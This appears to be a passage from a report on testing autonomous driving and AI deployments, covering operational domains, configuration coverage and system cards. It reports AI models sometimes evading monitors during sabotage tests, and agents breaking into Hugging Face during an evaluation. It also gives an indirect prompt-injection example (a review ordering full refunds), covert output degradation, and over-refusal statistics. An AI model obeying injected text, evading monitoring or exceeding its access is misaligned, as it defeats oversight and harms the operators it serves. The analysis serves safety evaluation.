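A simulator can also be wrong about how often crashes occur. *TeraSim* (2025) ran Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic and estimated a rate of 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, which the study puts at about 2,000 times the human rate. The study presents this as validation of the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but the assessment does not compare the estimate with Autoware's crash rate on real roads, which validation would require. The researchers also gave the planning software the true positions of all objects, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect a pedestrian or cone.

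The human rate in the comparison also seems to be in the wrong unit. At 1.86 crashes per million miles, it matches the national number of crashes divided by all miles driven. Waymo warns against comparing a single fleet with that figure, because a collision between two cars counts as one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. The rate for crashed vehicles is 3.3 per million miles, which would reduce the factor to about 1,300. Autoware would still do very badly, but the error shows that a simulated rate can easily mislead even when the simulation runs correctly.

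Waymo used simulation to address the lack of evidence on deaths. The company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its ADS in place of the drivers involved. The ADS avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study supports the claim that the ADS avoids the mistakes people make. It includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it cannot reveal fatal crashes that an ADS might cause through its own mistakes.

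The repairs provide the best public evidence of a gap between testing and the road. Waymo reported that it had successfully validated the school-bus update before deploying it, but the violations continued. It did not publish how much of that validation took place in simulation, so the cause of the gap could be the simulator, the choice of scenarios or the pass criterion.

### What each safeguard contributed

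Scenario tests were only one of several safeguards. Waymo also expanded in stages, extending its service south from San Francisco starting in August 2024 and adding freeways after years of driving on surface streets. Because of this, freeway miles were still few when the roadworks problem appeared, and the company could withdraw from freeways while continuing elsewhere. Expansion also brought the cars into new conditions, such as flash floods in San Antonio, and Waymo could not tell from a good record in Phoenix whether the cars would handle them.

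Field monitoring detected the first school-bus event within weeks of the faulty release. The Austin school district also kept its own count of violations, and police issued citations. An SPI for passing stopped buses would reveal a rise like the one in autumn 2025 even if no collision had occurred, provided the ADS or an independent observer recorded each event.

Software updates reach the whole fleet quickly. Waymo installed its school-bus fix on every car in less than two weeks, which would have been impossible if the repair had required a workshop visit. However, the fault had also spread through an update. Fast updates reduce the time that a known fault stays on the road but increase the number of cars that a new fault affects, so it is more important to repeat scenario tests before each release.

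We cannot tell how much each of these safeguards contributed to the low crash rate. Waymo's cars also have sensors that work better than human eyes in some conditions, have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone, and can get help from remote staff. The company evaluates every release with several methods, and its Safety Impact page gives no coverage figure to compare with the crash rate. No comparable fleet used the same software and monitoring with fewer scenario tests.

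Recall reports could provide some of the missing evidence. They already describe the defect, its history and the remedy. If they also stated whether the failure scenario was in the test set before release, and with what parameter values and pass criterion, engineers could count how many road failures came from missing scenarios and how many from tests that the ADS should not have passed.

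## Describing the operational domain of an AI model

When California banned Waymo from its freeways, everyone involved knew which roads the ban covered, and anyone with a map could check whether a car was on one. A limit on an AI model, such as "for customer service only", is harder to define and check. But someone must describe the conditions in which a model runs before anyone can measure how well tests cover them.

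### Khlaaf's operating envelope

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed an ODD for AI systems in general. She argues that most audits examine a model's general properties without defining the conditions in which it will operate. This makes the risk "intractable" to assess for a model that can write advertisements, summarise court files and answer medical questions, because each application brings its own risks. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and considers it unproductive to start by evaluating a model for every conceivable task.

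Her taxonomy has five categories. The last column shows how she fills them in for software that classifies images of skin cancer.

| Category | Contents | Skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 fields, such as health, law and finance | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, from end users to the people who label training data | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise, such as data, source code or an interface | Training data |
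| Protected characteristics | Race, age, disability and others | Race |
| Assets | Data, computing power, money, staff and others | Data |

Assessors go through the categories and look for hazards that arise when the categories interact. They rate each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In the example, the training data do not adequately represent some groups of patients, so the classifier may miss a cancer or call it benign when someone uses it on a patient with non-white skin. In ISO 21448 terms, the classifier has a performance insufficiency, and the patient's skin tone is the triggering condition. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. Developers then take measures against it, and the assessors rate it again.

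The B does not come from a calculation. Khlaaf leaves likelihood estimates out of her method, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The frequency of the hazard also depends on where doctors use the classifier. The hazard arises much more often in a clinic where 60% of patients have darker skin than in one where 2% do, so even a single application needs exposure data for each place of use.

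The taxonomy also covers more than operating conditions. In another of Khlaaf's examples, hateful material in the training data harms the person who labels it, which happens before the system operates. Much like the prompts in UL 4600, her categories help assessors think of hazards, but they don't set limits that a test could cover, because "human health" has no range of values, unlike the gap in a cut-in.

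### Models sold for open-ended uses

*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt et al., 2024) concludes that it is "practically impossible" to construct an ODD for a foundation model, a general model that others adapt to their own tasks. An ODD systematically describes the possible inputs, but a foundation model can be given any number of tasks from an unlimited number of fields. No collection of test results could show that it "can do everything".

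They add that the same function carries different risks in different applications. Software that recognises people can switch on a porch light, or it can help a driverless train avoid hitting someone. Reducing one risk can also increase another, for example when a fairer model is less accurate, and which risk matters more depends on the application.

The objection rules out a single ODD for a whole model, but it does not affect Khlaaf's proposal, because she asks for an assessment of each application, as Mock and colleagues also recommend. Finding someone to do these assessments is difficult because the developer, who knows the model, does not know all its uses. The operator knows the use, but Mock and colleagues warn that applications based on these models are so quick and easy to build that their makers may skip quality assurance.

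Some applications have a clear boundary. Mock and colleagues describe a task in which a language model reads about coin flips and works out whether the coin shows heads or tails. The domain is limited to texts with at most two flips, which simple software could count. The boundary is less clear for a chatbot that helps customers repair their internet connection. A request for a cake recipe is clearly outside its domain, but a customer might ask whether it is safe to put the router next to a baby's cot. Although that question concerns the router, a wrong answer could do a different kind of harm from a failed repair.

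### Seven layers of a deployment

Khlaaf's taxonomy, published in March 2023, has no separate entries for operator prompts, retrieval or memory. The table below divides a deployment into seven layers, using an imaginary online shop's assistant as the example. This division is original to this report and is meant to make AI deployments comparable with the six layers of a driving scenario.

| Layer | What to record | The shop's assistant | Who determines it |
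|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator instructions | The full operator prompt | "Answer questions about orders and close cases quickly" | Operator |
| 2. Tools and permissions | Each tool, its limits, and which actions need approval | Looks up orders and refunds up to €100 without approval | Operator |
| 3. Retrieved material | The sources, and who can write in them | Returns policy and product reviews | Operator and outside authors |
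| 4. Memory | What the system keeps, about whom and for how long | Each customer's complaints, for 90 days | Operator and users |
| 5. Fine-tuning | Training data and method | 5,000 earlier chats | Operator |
| 6. Safeguards | Filters, monitors and human checks | The developer's misuse filter and the shop's privacy filter | Developer and operator |
| 7. Users and languages | Who uses the system, for what, and in which languages | Mostly adults, writing in German or Turkish | Users |

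The first six layers make up the deployment configuration, and the seventh describes the people who use it. A full description would also include the model version and its settings, such as how much computation it may use for an answer.

One layer can determine how much a weakness in another matters. A customer could write in a review that assistants must refund the product in full. If the assistant retrieves the review and obeys it, the customer has succeeded with an indirect prompt injection, an attack through instructions hidden in third-party material. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of such attacks in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23%, so about one in 480 still succeeded. If the assistant can only look up orders, a successful attack produces a wrong answer, but with the refund tool it costs the shop up to €100.

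### What physical conditions make easier

The six driving layers mostly contain physical things that engineers can measure. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, define an ODD for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, the failure to detect a pedestrian, and trace the conditions that contribute to it. They express light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, fog in metres of visibility and speed in km/h. While the car drives, a statistical model uses the car's sensor readings to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

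Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used software to learn more precise limits from simulations. Two of their published rules contradict each other. In the same light and fog, one puts all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is no more than 1.84 cm of rain per hour. An engineer can spot such a mistake because the quantities have familiar units and it is clear whether higher or lower values are more dangerous.

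Operator prompts have no such units. "Refund up to €50" and "refund up to €5,000" differ by a few characters, but the possible loss is a hundred times greater with the second. Two long prompts with hardly a word in common may lead to the same behaviour. So an operator can't tell from the text alone whether a new prompt is close to a tested one.

A configuration can also change much faster than a road. According to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic introduced a test feature with its Claude Opus 5 model that lets programmers change the available tools during a conversation. A description of the configuration made at the start of a conversation may therefore be wrong by the end.

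AI deployments are easier to record than traffic because most of their layers exist as text or program code. The shop can keep an exact copy of every prompt, tool call and retrieved document, whereas a car's sensors may miss the ice on the roof of a lorry. These records belong to the shop, however. Researchers could film motorway traffic with drones and publish the data, but they have no comparable way to observe the prompts and tools that businesses use.

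### Deriving a domain from recorded use

Operators could use such records to describe the domain after the fact instead of listing its conditions in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method of this kind at the German Aerospace Center. It has four steps:

1. Engineers record the conditions in which the system operates, each as a point x_i with one number per parameter.
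2. Each point gets a local affinity function α_i(x), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. The software combines them into a total affinity, α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − α_i(x)), where the product runs over all recorded points.
4. A new condition x counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold.

If a new condition has an affinity of 0.6 to one recorded point, 0.5 to another, and almost none to the rest, its total affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Engineers use held-out recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of ordinary conditions, such as 10%. If they know that certain conditions lie outside the ODD, the software narrows the functions around nearby recorded points until the affinity of those conditions is low enough.

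Christensen and colleagues tried this on two parts of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded points. They already knew the correct ODDs, so they could check the result. At the 10% threshold, more than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the correct ODD. However, it accepted only 59% and 46% of the points inside the correct ODDs, because the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain.

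The method therefore guards against unrecorded conditions, but not against dangerous conditions that were recorded. Christensen and colleagues point out that the result shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the shop's assistant has been paying refunds to the wrong customers for months, those conversations are inside its derived domain.

Applying the method to prompts would also require turning text into numbers. Neural networks can do this by producing embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. The two refund prompts would probably have similar embeddings, despite the difference in possible loss. Christensen and colleagues chose not to use neural networks to detect unusual conditions, because such a network would need its own safety assurance and even its own ODD. Embeddings would raise the same problem before any detection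 begins, because engineers would need a neural network to calculate the distances between prompts.

### Who can see the boundary

A carmaker defines the ODD, builds the sensors that detect its limits, and programs the car to stop at those limits. For an AI model, different parties do these jobs. The operator writes most of the configuration, while the developer controls the model and some of the safeguards.

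If the shop runs its assistant through the developer's servers, the prompt and the conversation pass through those servers. The developer can see from them that a tool called "refund" exists, but not whether the shop's software enforces the €100 limit. The developer also may not know that a customer is twelve years old, or what happens to an answer after the shop receives it.

A developer that lets people download a model loses even this partial view. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small for download in November 2026 under a permissive licence. Anyone can now run that model on their own computers with any prompt and tools, and without any safeguards the developer runs on its servers.

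### Policies, permissions and runtime checks

Developers set some limits through usage policies, which forbid certain applications, much as a car's manual may warn against driving on unpaved roads. A policy restrains operators who intend to comply, but the developer has to find those who don't. Anthropic recognised this weakness in the first version of the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it added technical safeguards because a ban alone would favour the people most willing to break it.

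Those safeguards were to reduce Claude's effectiveness at such work without telling the user. An operator in a related field could then get poor answers because of a limit it doesn't know about. It might blame its own prompt, and it could not include the limit in a description of the domain.

Developers can also restrict who gets access. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has verified, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Vetting establishes who the customer is, but not whether an employee of an approved company is testing that company's own network or somebody else's.

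Permission limits come closest to the geofencing that keeps a car off unapproved roads, because they don't depend on recognising the situation. If the refund software rejects every amount over €100, no wording of a complaint can change that. However, the limit has to match the harm. A customer could obtain ten refunds of €100 without ever exceeding it. Two recent products apply the same principle of limiting permissions. According to FORSMILE, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve each purchase and hides the card details from the AI agent, while NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts what an agent can execute.

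The value of human approval depends on how carefully the person reviews each request. Khlaaf lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", from correcting errors to being a "warm body", and argues that leaving the role vague obscures the risk. An employee who has to approve 300 refunds an hour has twelve seconds for each and will probably catch few mistakes.

Runtime checks monitor what the system is doing. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools for misaligned behaviour, such as the model exceeding its authority. This monitoring is meant to detect hazards, not departures from a particular operator's domain. It would not flag a cake recipe from the internet helpdesk, and it might not flag advice about the baby's cot either. The operator needs a separate check for these, and has to write down the limit before the check can enforce it.

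The model can enforce limits set in the operator prompt. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. Those tests covered attacks on existing instructions, so they are weaker evidence of how the model handles an honest customer's request that the prompt does not mention.

Monitoring an AI model also poses a problem that sensing rain does not, because the model can react to being monitored. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. This finding comes mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall.

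Safeguards can also be too strict. TecAdmin cites Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Some permitted uses were therefore outside the older model's practical boundary but may be inside the newer model's, even though the operators changed only the version.

Once a check detects that a system has left its domain, the system needs a safe way to stop. A chatbot can decline to answer or pass the conversation to an employee. An agent that is rebooking a trip may already have cancelled the old flight when a monitor interrupts it, and stopping there leaves the traveller with no flight. The domain limit therefore needs an argument that the response to crossing it is safe, as the snow exclusion does under UL 4600.

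### What system cards disclose

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model and the safety tests they ran on it. The cards discussed here date from June to September 2026, and both companies have released newer models since. OpenAI's card for Astra states a different configuration for different tests:

| What OpenAI tested | Configuration |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests based on difficult real conversations | Model without system-level safeguards |
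| Conversations about self-harm and violence | Also with a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat the model's refusals | Model without production safeguards |
| Safety for users under 18 | With the protections for that age group |
| Harmful requests to an agent | Includes chats with connected plugins, through which the model can act |
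| Misaligned behaviour in programming | Simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is similar in this respect. Anthropic tested the model as a programming agent and in control of a computer, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. It also tested a variant with reduced safety training to find out how well the model could run a covert influence campaign.

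These statements mostly concern the sixth layer, safeguards, and to some extent the second, tools. Tests without safeguards show what the model does if they fail. If the safeguards only block harmful output, the deployed system should do at least as well as the model did in these tests. Safeguards can make a large difference. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented this.

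A retailer cannot estimate its own risk from either card. The Codex simulation used OpenAI's internal tasks, whose instructions and users do not resemble a retailer's. The term "connected plugins" also covers anything from a calendar to a payment service. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not prove that the model is reliable across settings.

Developers also apply results from one configuration to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. For the previous pair, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly, because the underlying model is the same. According to 4o4-ai, OpenAI generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computation.

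The inference from Mythos to Fable is reasonable for tendencies that come from training, but it would be much weaker for behaviour that depends on the prompt. The June card for the same two models includes an example. Anthropic found that responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that child safety needed improvement in some areas. It largely dealt with both problems by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product, and was working on a training fix for later models. Operators that build their own products on the model write their own prompts, so they would not benefit from the prompt change unless they added similar instructions.

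Cards can also change after release. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark because the original tests had been misconfigured. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. This new kind of deployment appeared after the model was already on the market, and OpenAI could describe it because it was also the operator. When another company builds an always-on agent on the same model, no one is obliged to add an appendix to OpenAI's card.

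## Applying the coverage measures to AI deployment configurations

A developer can test a set of configurations that represents the products operators have not built yet. To choose this set and measure its coverage, the developer has to turn the layers of a deployment into factors with a limited number of values.

### An invented example with eight factors

In this invented example, a developer sells one model to companies that build customer assistants, and sorts the companies' products by eight factors. The last factor is the scaffold, the program that controls when the model is called and what input it gets.

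| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Operator prompt (6) | Friendly persona, speed first, sales first, refuse when unsure, ask when unclear, detailed rulebook |
| Tools (5) | None, order lookup, refunds, email, web search |
| Retrieved material (4) | None, company documents, customer reviews, open web |
| Memory (3) | None, 90 days, unlimited |
| Fine-tuning (4) | None, tone of voice, past chats, specialist knowledge |
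| User language (5) | English, German, Turkish, Arabic, mixed |
| Safeguards (3) | Developer's filter, operator's filter as well, human approval as well |
| Scaffold (2) | One call to the model, task split among several calls |

The factors allow 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 43,200 configurations, which contain 442 pairs and 3,440 triples of values from different factors. Covering all pairs takes at least 30 configurations, because each of the six kinds of prompt has to appear with each of the five sets of tools. Covering all triples takes at least 150, because each of those 30 combinations also has to appear with each of the five languages.

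These numbers are far smaller than the 8 × 10^23 concrete scenarios of a motorway cut-in. Running each configuration 100 times would take 4.32 million runs. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) analysed a similar number of responses, 2.4 million. A large developer could test the whole grid with short conversations, though not with agent tasks that take an hour each. Interpreting the values is harder, because "speed first" stands for every prompt an operator might write to that effect, whereas a gap of 25 m is the same in every test.

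### What 100 clean runs show

A run here is one conversation, starting with a request that a user of that configuration might send. If the developer runs one configuration 100 times without a failure, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate is about 3% with 95% confidence. An assistant that has 10,000 conversations a day could still fail in about 300 of them. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

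If all 30 configurations of a pairwise suite pass 100 runs each, those 3,000 runs put the configurations' average failure rate below 0.1%. But the average would be 0.1% if one configuration failed in 3% of runs and the other 29 never failed.

The bound requires independent runs. The developer can start each conversation afresh, which is easier than finding independent kilometres on the road. When memory is on, however, a mistake in one conversation may affect the next, so the developer has to treat a customer's whole history as one run.

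Large experiments usually use another AI model, called a judge, to recognise failures. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the judge's prompt. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judges, which agreed closely on whether a model had refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.99) but only weakly on whether it had complied with harmful ones (0.36). If a judge misses half of all failures, 100 runs with no reported failures limit the true failure rate to about 6% instead of 3%. The developer therefore needs people to check a sample of the judge's decisions, including those where it found no failure.

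### How much safety results change with the configuration

Two large experiments suggest that safety depends on the configuration, and that the effect differs from model to model. Testing only one configuration may therefore not be enough.

Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, which is where an operator puts its instructions. They wrote prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking when a request is unclear, each at three levels of clarity and in three wordings. They gave 13 models the same requests under all these prompts. A model that refuses more unsafe requests may be better at recognising them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. To tell these apart, they used two measures from signal detection theory:

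d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means it refuses more readily.

The prompts mainly changed c. Its average fell from 0.55 when the prompt put answering first to 0.30 when it put refusing first, and it fell for all 13 models. Average d′ varied much less, from 2.25 to 2.46. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more without reliably improving d′. For a model with the average d′ of 2.37, putting answering first instead of refusing would lower the refusal rate from 81% to 74% for unsafe requests and from 7% to 4% for safe ones. Some of the unsafe requests that the model does not refuse would get clarifying questions or safe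 alternatives.

Most of this evidence comes from open models that are weaker than the leading ones. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) kept the test questions the same and changed the scaffold. It tested six leading models from February 2026 on four benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks) and correct refusal. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, answers them in separate calls, and merges the results. The table shows the share of safe answers and the change in percentage points, based on 60,112 scored answers.

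| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (without sycophancy) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

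Map-reduce had an average effect close to zero on the sycophancy questions, but it lowered the score of Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. An operator who knew only the average would have wrongly expected little change in either model.

Part of the loss under map-reduce arises because three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. In a separate comparison, open-ended versions of the same items scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 higher on bias, although the two formats were also scored differently. A customer assistant that answers open questions has no answer options to drop, but its scaffold could drop a line of the operator prompt in the same way, such as a rule against giving medical advice.

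The small effect of ReAct is weak evidence about how much tools matter. The models had only a calculator, a text search within the question and a scratchpad, none of which could pay a refund, and they used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. Neither experiment varied retrieval, memory, fine-tuning, user language or safeguards, so the experiments provide no evidence about these five of the eight factors in the example.

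A model's answers also depend on who is asking. Gringras cites a test in which five models gave less information about the same clinical case when the question came from a patient than when it came from a physician.

Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration separately. Coverage measures would be useful if they could justify testing fewer.

### Covering pairs and triples of settings

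A developer can calculate t-wise coverage from the list of factors and values, without usage data. At 100% pairwise coverage, every pair of values from different factors, such as the refund tool and customer reviews, has occurred together in at least one tested configuration. The 30 configurations contain at most 1,680 of the 3,440 triples, so their 3-wise coverage is 49% or less. They could omit the combination of the refund tool, customer reviews and a "speed first" prompt.

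Some combinations are impossible. If human approval applies only to actions that use tools, an assistant without tools cannot have it, which leaves 441 pairs to cover. Treating the tools as alternatives is also too simple, because a real assistant may have both email and refunds. The developer can instead make each tool a separate factor with the values "on" and "off", which adds few tests to a pairwise suite. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) shows that six tests cover every pair of values for ten such factors, and by its formula eight are enough for 35.

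A model's answers vary from run to run, so a configuration can contain a dangerous pair and still pass. If the pair causes a failure in 3% of runs, 100 runs have a 95% chance of revealing it. If it causes a failure in 0.1% of runs, the chance is below 10%. A coverage figure for an AI model is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also states how many times each configuration was run.

Covering every pair of settings is enough only if no failure depends on a combination of more than two. In ordinary software, failures typically involve one or two parameters, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. For AI agents, the closest test of this condition is in *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026). Liu tested all 32 on/off combinations of five agent components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection).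 The main experiment measured how well Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered questions that require facts from several articles, so it tested ability rather than safety.

The result supports small suites less strongly than it first appears to. A formula that gives each component the same effect regardless of what else is switched on explained 91.6% of the variation between configurations. It also predicted configurations left out of the calculation better than a formula with extra terms for pairs of components. But tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation in the published scores, partly because the agent could not submit answers properly without it. The fixed effects of the other four components explain only about 40% of the remaining variation.

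Liu also found that a component's effect could change direction depending on what else the agent had. Structured reasoning lowered the score when the agent had only tools, but raised it when the agent also had planning and reflection. Reasoning and reflection each lowered the tool-using agent's score when added alone, but adding both lowered it only slightly. The sum of their separate effects predicts a score of 0.144, while the agent scored 0.271. Liu rightly treats this three-way effect as exploratory. In the repetition with ten random seeds, the same calculation predicts 0.175 and the agent scored 0.220, a gap about a third as large. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the tested configurations scored almost the same, so interactions may matter less in stronger models, at least for this kind of task.

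In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested pairwise suites directly. They gave four small models 1,500 questions about images and altered both the image and the question, for example by blurring the image and adding typing errors to the question. The image and the question could each be altered in five ways at four strengths, which made 400 combinations. They ran all 400, so they could check what a smaller suite would have missed.

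Many failures appeared only in combination. Two of the models were versions of Qwen. Among the questions that these models answered correctly after every single change, 26% and 29% failed under at least one combination, even though only about 0.5% of the combined tests failed. With 25 tests per question, the share of affected questions that each method found was:

| Choice of the 25 tests | Affected questions found, by model |
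|---|---|
| At random | 40–46% |
| Every pair of values covered | 51–57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61–68% |
| Combinations that most often made other models fail | 66–80% |

The pairwise suite tested every pair of values, so it would have found any question that fails whenever two particular values occur together. It missed at least 43% of the affected questions, so their failures depended on three or four values together. The experiment shows that full pairwise coverage can leave nearly half of the vulnerable cases undiscovered, though the models were small and the failures were wrong answers, not unsafe ones.

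The interactions that matter for safety may also involve pairs that nobody would think to test. Gringras tried another scaffold, in which a model calls itself repeatedly, and found that restrictive system prompt instructions stopped the scaffold from working as designed in all ten test cases with GPT-5.2. A pairwise suite would include this combination if the developer had listed both that kind of prompt and that scaffold.

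Pairwise suites are therefore a reasonable way to search for faults, but they can't justify a claim that none remain. A developer can improve the search by focusing on the settings that could do the most harm. Covering every triple that includes the refund tool takes at least 30 configurations, compared with 150 for all triples. The weights that Cheng and colleagues proposed for driving data serve the same purpose. If the developer requires three tests for each of the 27 pairs that include the refund tool, the required total rises only from 442 to 496. The results from other models in Wan and Wang's experiment also suggest starting with the configurations in which earlier models failed.

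### When two prompts count as the same

All these counts rely on one tested prompt representing its category. If one in ten "speed first" prompts leads the model to pay refunds without checking the order, a test with a single wording has a 90% chance of missing this. The zero-failure bound applies to wordings as it does to kilometres, so the developer needs about 29 different prompts in the category to have a 95% chance of including one that causes the failure. Three wordings, the number Gupta and Tanwisuth used for each condition, would give a 27% chance.

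In Liu's experiment, rewording the component instructions without changing their meaning changed how the six configurations ranked. The rankings from three versions of the instructions agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.49, although tools alone beat the full set of components in all three. In a preliminary test, the best order of the planning and tool-use instructions scored 62% higher than the worst. T-wise coverage treats these orders as equal if both fall into a single category such as "planning and tools".

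The size of a test suite also depends on how the developer divides an input into factors. In Wan and Wang's experiment, 25 tests cover every pair if the kind and the strength of a change are separate factors. If each altered image and each altered question counts as a separate value, covering every pair takes all 400 tests. The second count better matches how the images and questions were made, because software generated each strength separately and a stronger change was not simply more of a weaker one. Developers face the same choice with prompts, because "priority" and "clarity" are convenient to treat as separate factors, but the model receives a complete text.

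In driving, inferring safety between two tested gaps requires a way to measure the distance between test points and a limit on how fast behaviour changes with that distance. Wan and Wang's tests had a scale of strengths, but a model that passed at the strongest level could still fail one level below. For one of the Qwen models, reducing only the strength of the question change by one level exposed more than half of the failures that full-strength tests had missed. Operator prompts lack even such a scale, so coverage by volume, which gives credit for proofs about whole regions of the scenario space, has no counterpart for them. It may still work for numerical settings, such as a refund limit that the shop's software enforces.

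### Tags and combined scores

Tag-based coverage needs a labelled set of test conversations. The 32 values in the example can serve as tags and the kinds of customer request as categories. With 20 kinds of request and a target of ten examples for each pairing, 1,200 conversations are enough for 100% coverage, meaning that every value appears at least ten times with every kind of request. The measure is useful for finding gaps, such as a lack of Turkish conversations in which a customer mentions self-harm.

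The score does not measure combinations of settings. The developer could reach 100% with six of the 43,200 configurations, because six are enough for every value to appear once. Those six contain at most 168 of the 442 pairs of values, or 38%. With a single category of request called "customer service", 60 conversations would be enough to reach 100%.

de Gelder and colleagues also measured how much of the recorded traffic belonged to any scenario at all, and similar checks are possible for conversations. A developer can calculate the share of recorded messages that fit at least one kind of request, in place of the share of recorded time. Instead of road users, it can count the sources of text that reach the model, such as customers, reviews and tool results, and check how many appear in a test.

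Some tools combine several measures into one number. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, takes the geometric mean of five kinds of coverage, including the shares of available tools and intended models that the tests used. If any of the five is zero, the total is zero, so a developer can't hide a complete gap. Smaller gaps are less visible. A test suite that covered half the intended models and scored 100% on the other four measures would still score 87% overall. Gringras gives another reason for caution about single numbers, estimating the reliability of one combined safety score across the four benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

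The scaffold is ordinary program code, so developers can measure how much of it their tests exercise without inventing categories. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) did this for the conditions in agent programs that depend on a model's output. Existing tests fully covered 14 of the 98 conditions that control the order of an agent's work and left 62 uncovered. They fully covered 9 of the 51 conditions that handle error recovery. Coverage was highest for conditions that enforce policies, at 15 of 30. In the example, such a condition might stop a refund when the order number does not exist. A developer could close these gaps with conventional software tests, but those tests would not show how often the model wrongly requests a refund.

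### Weighting configurations by use

To calculate exposure-weighted coverage, the developer needs records of which configurations operators use and how often. A score of 100% would mean the tests included every configuration in use during the recorded period. In the example, the 30 most common configurations might account for 70% of conversations, while 30 configurations chosen for pairwise coverage account for only 5%. Testing the most common configurations provides more evidence about the typical customer, although the pairwise set is more likely to reveal problems caused by unusual combinations.

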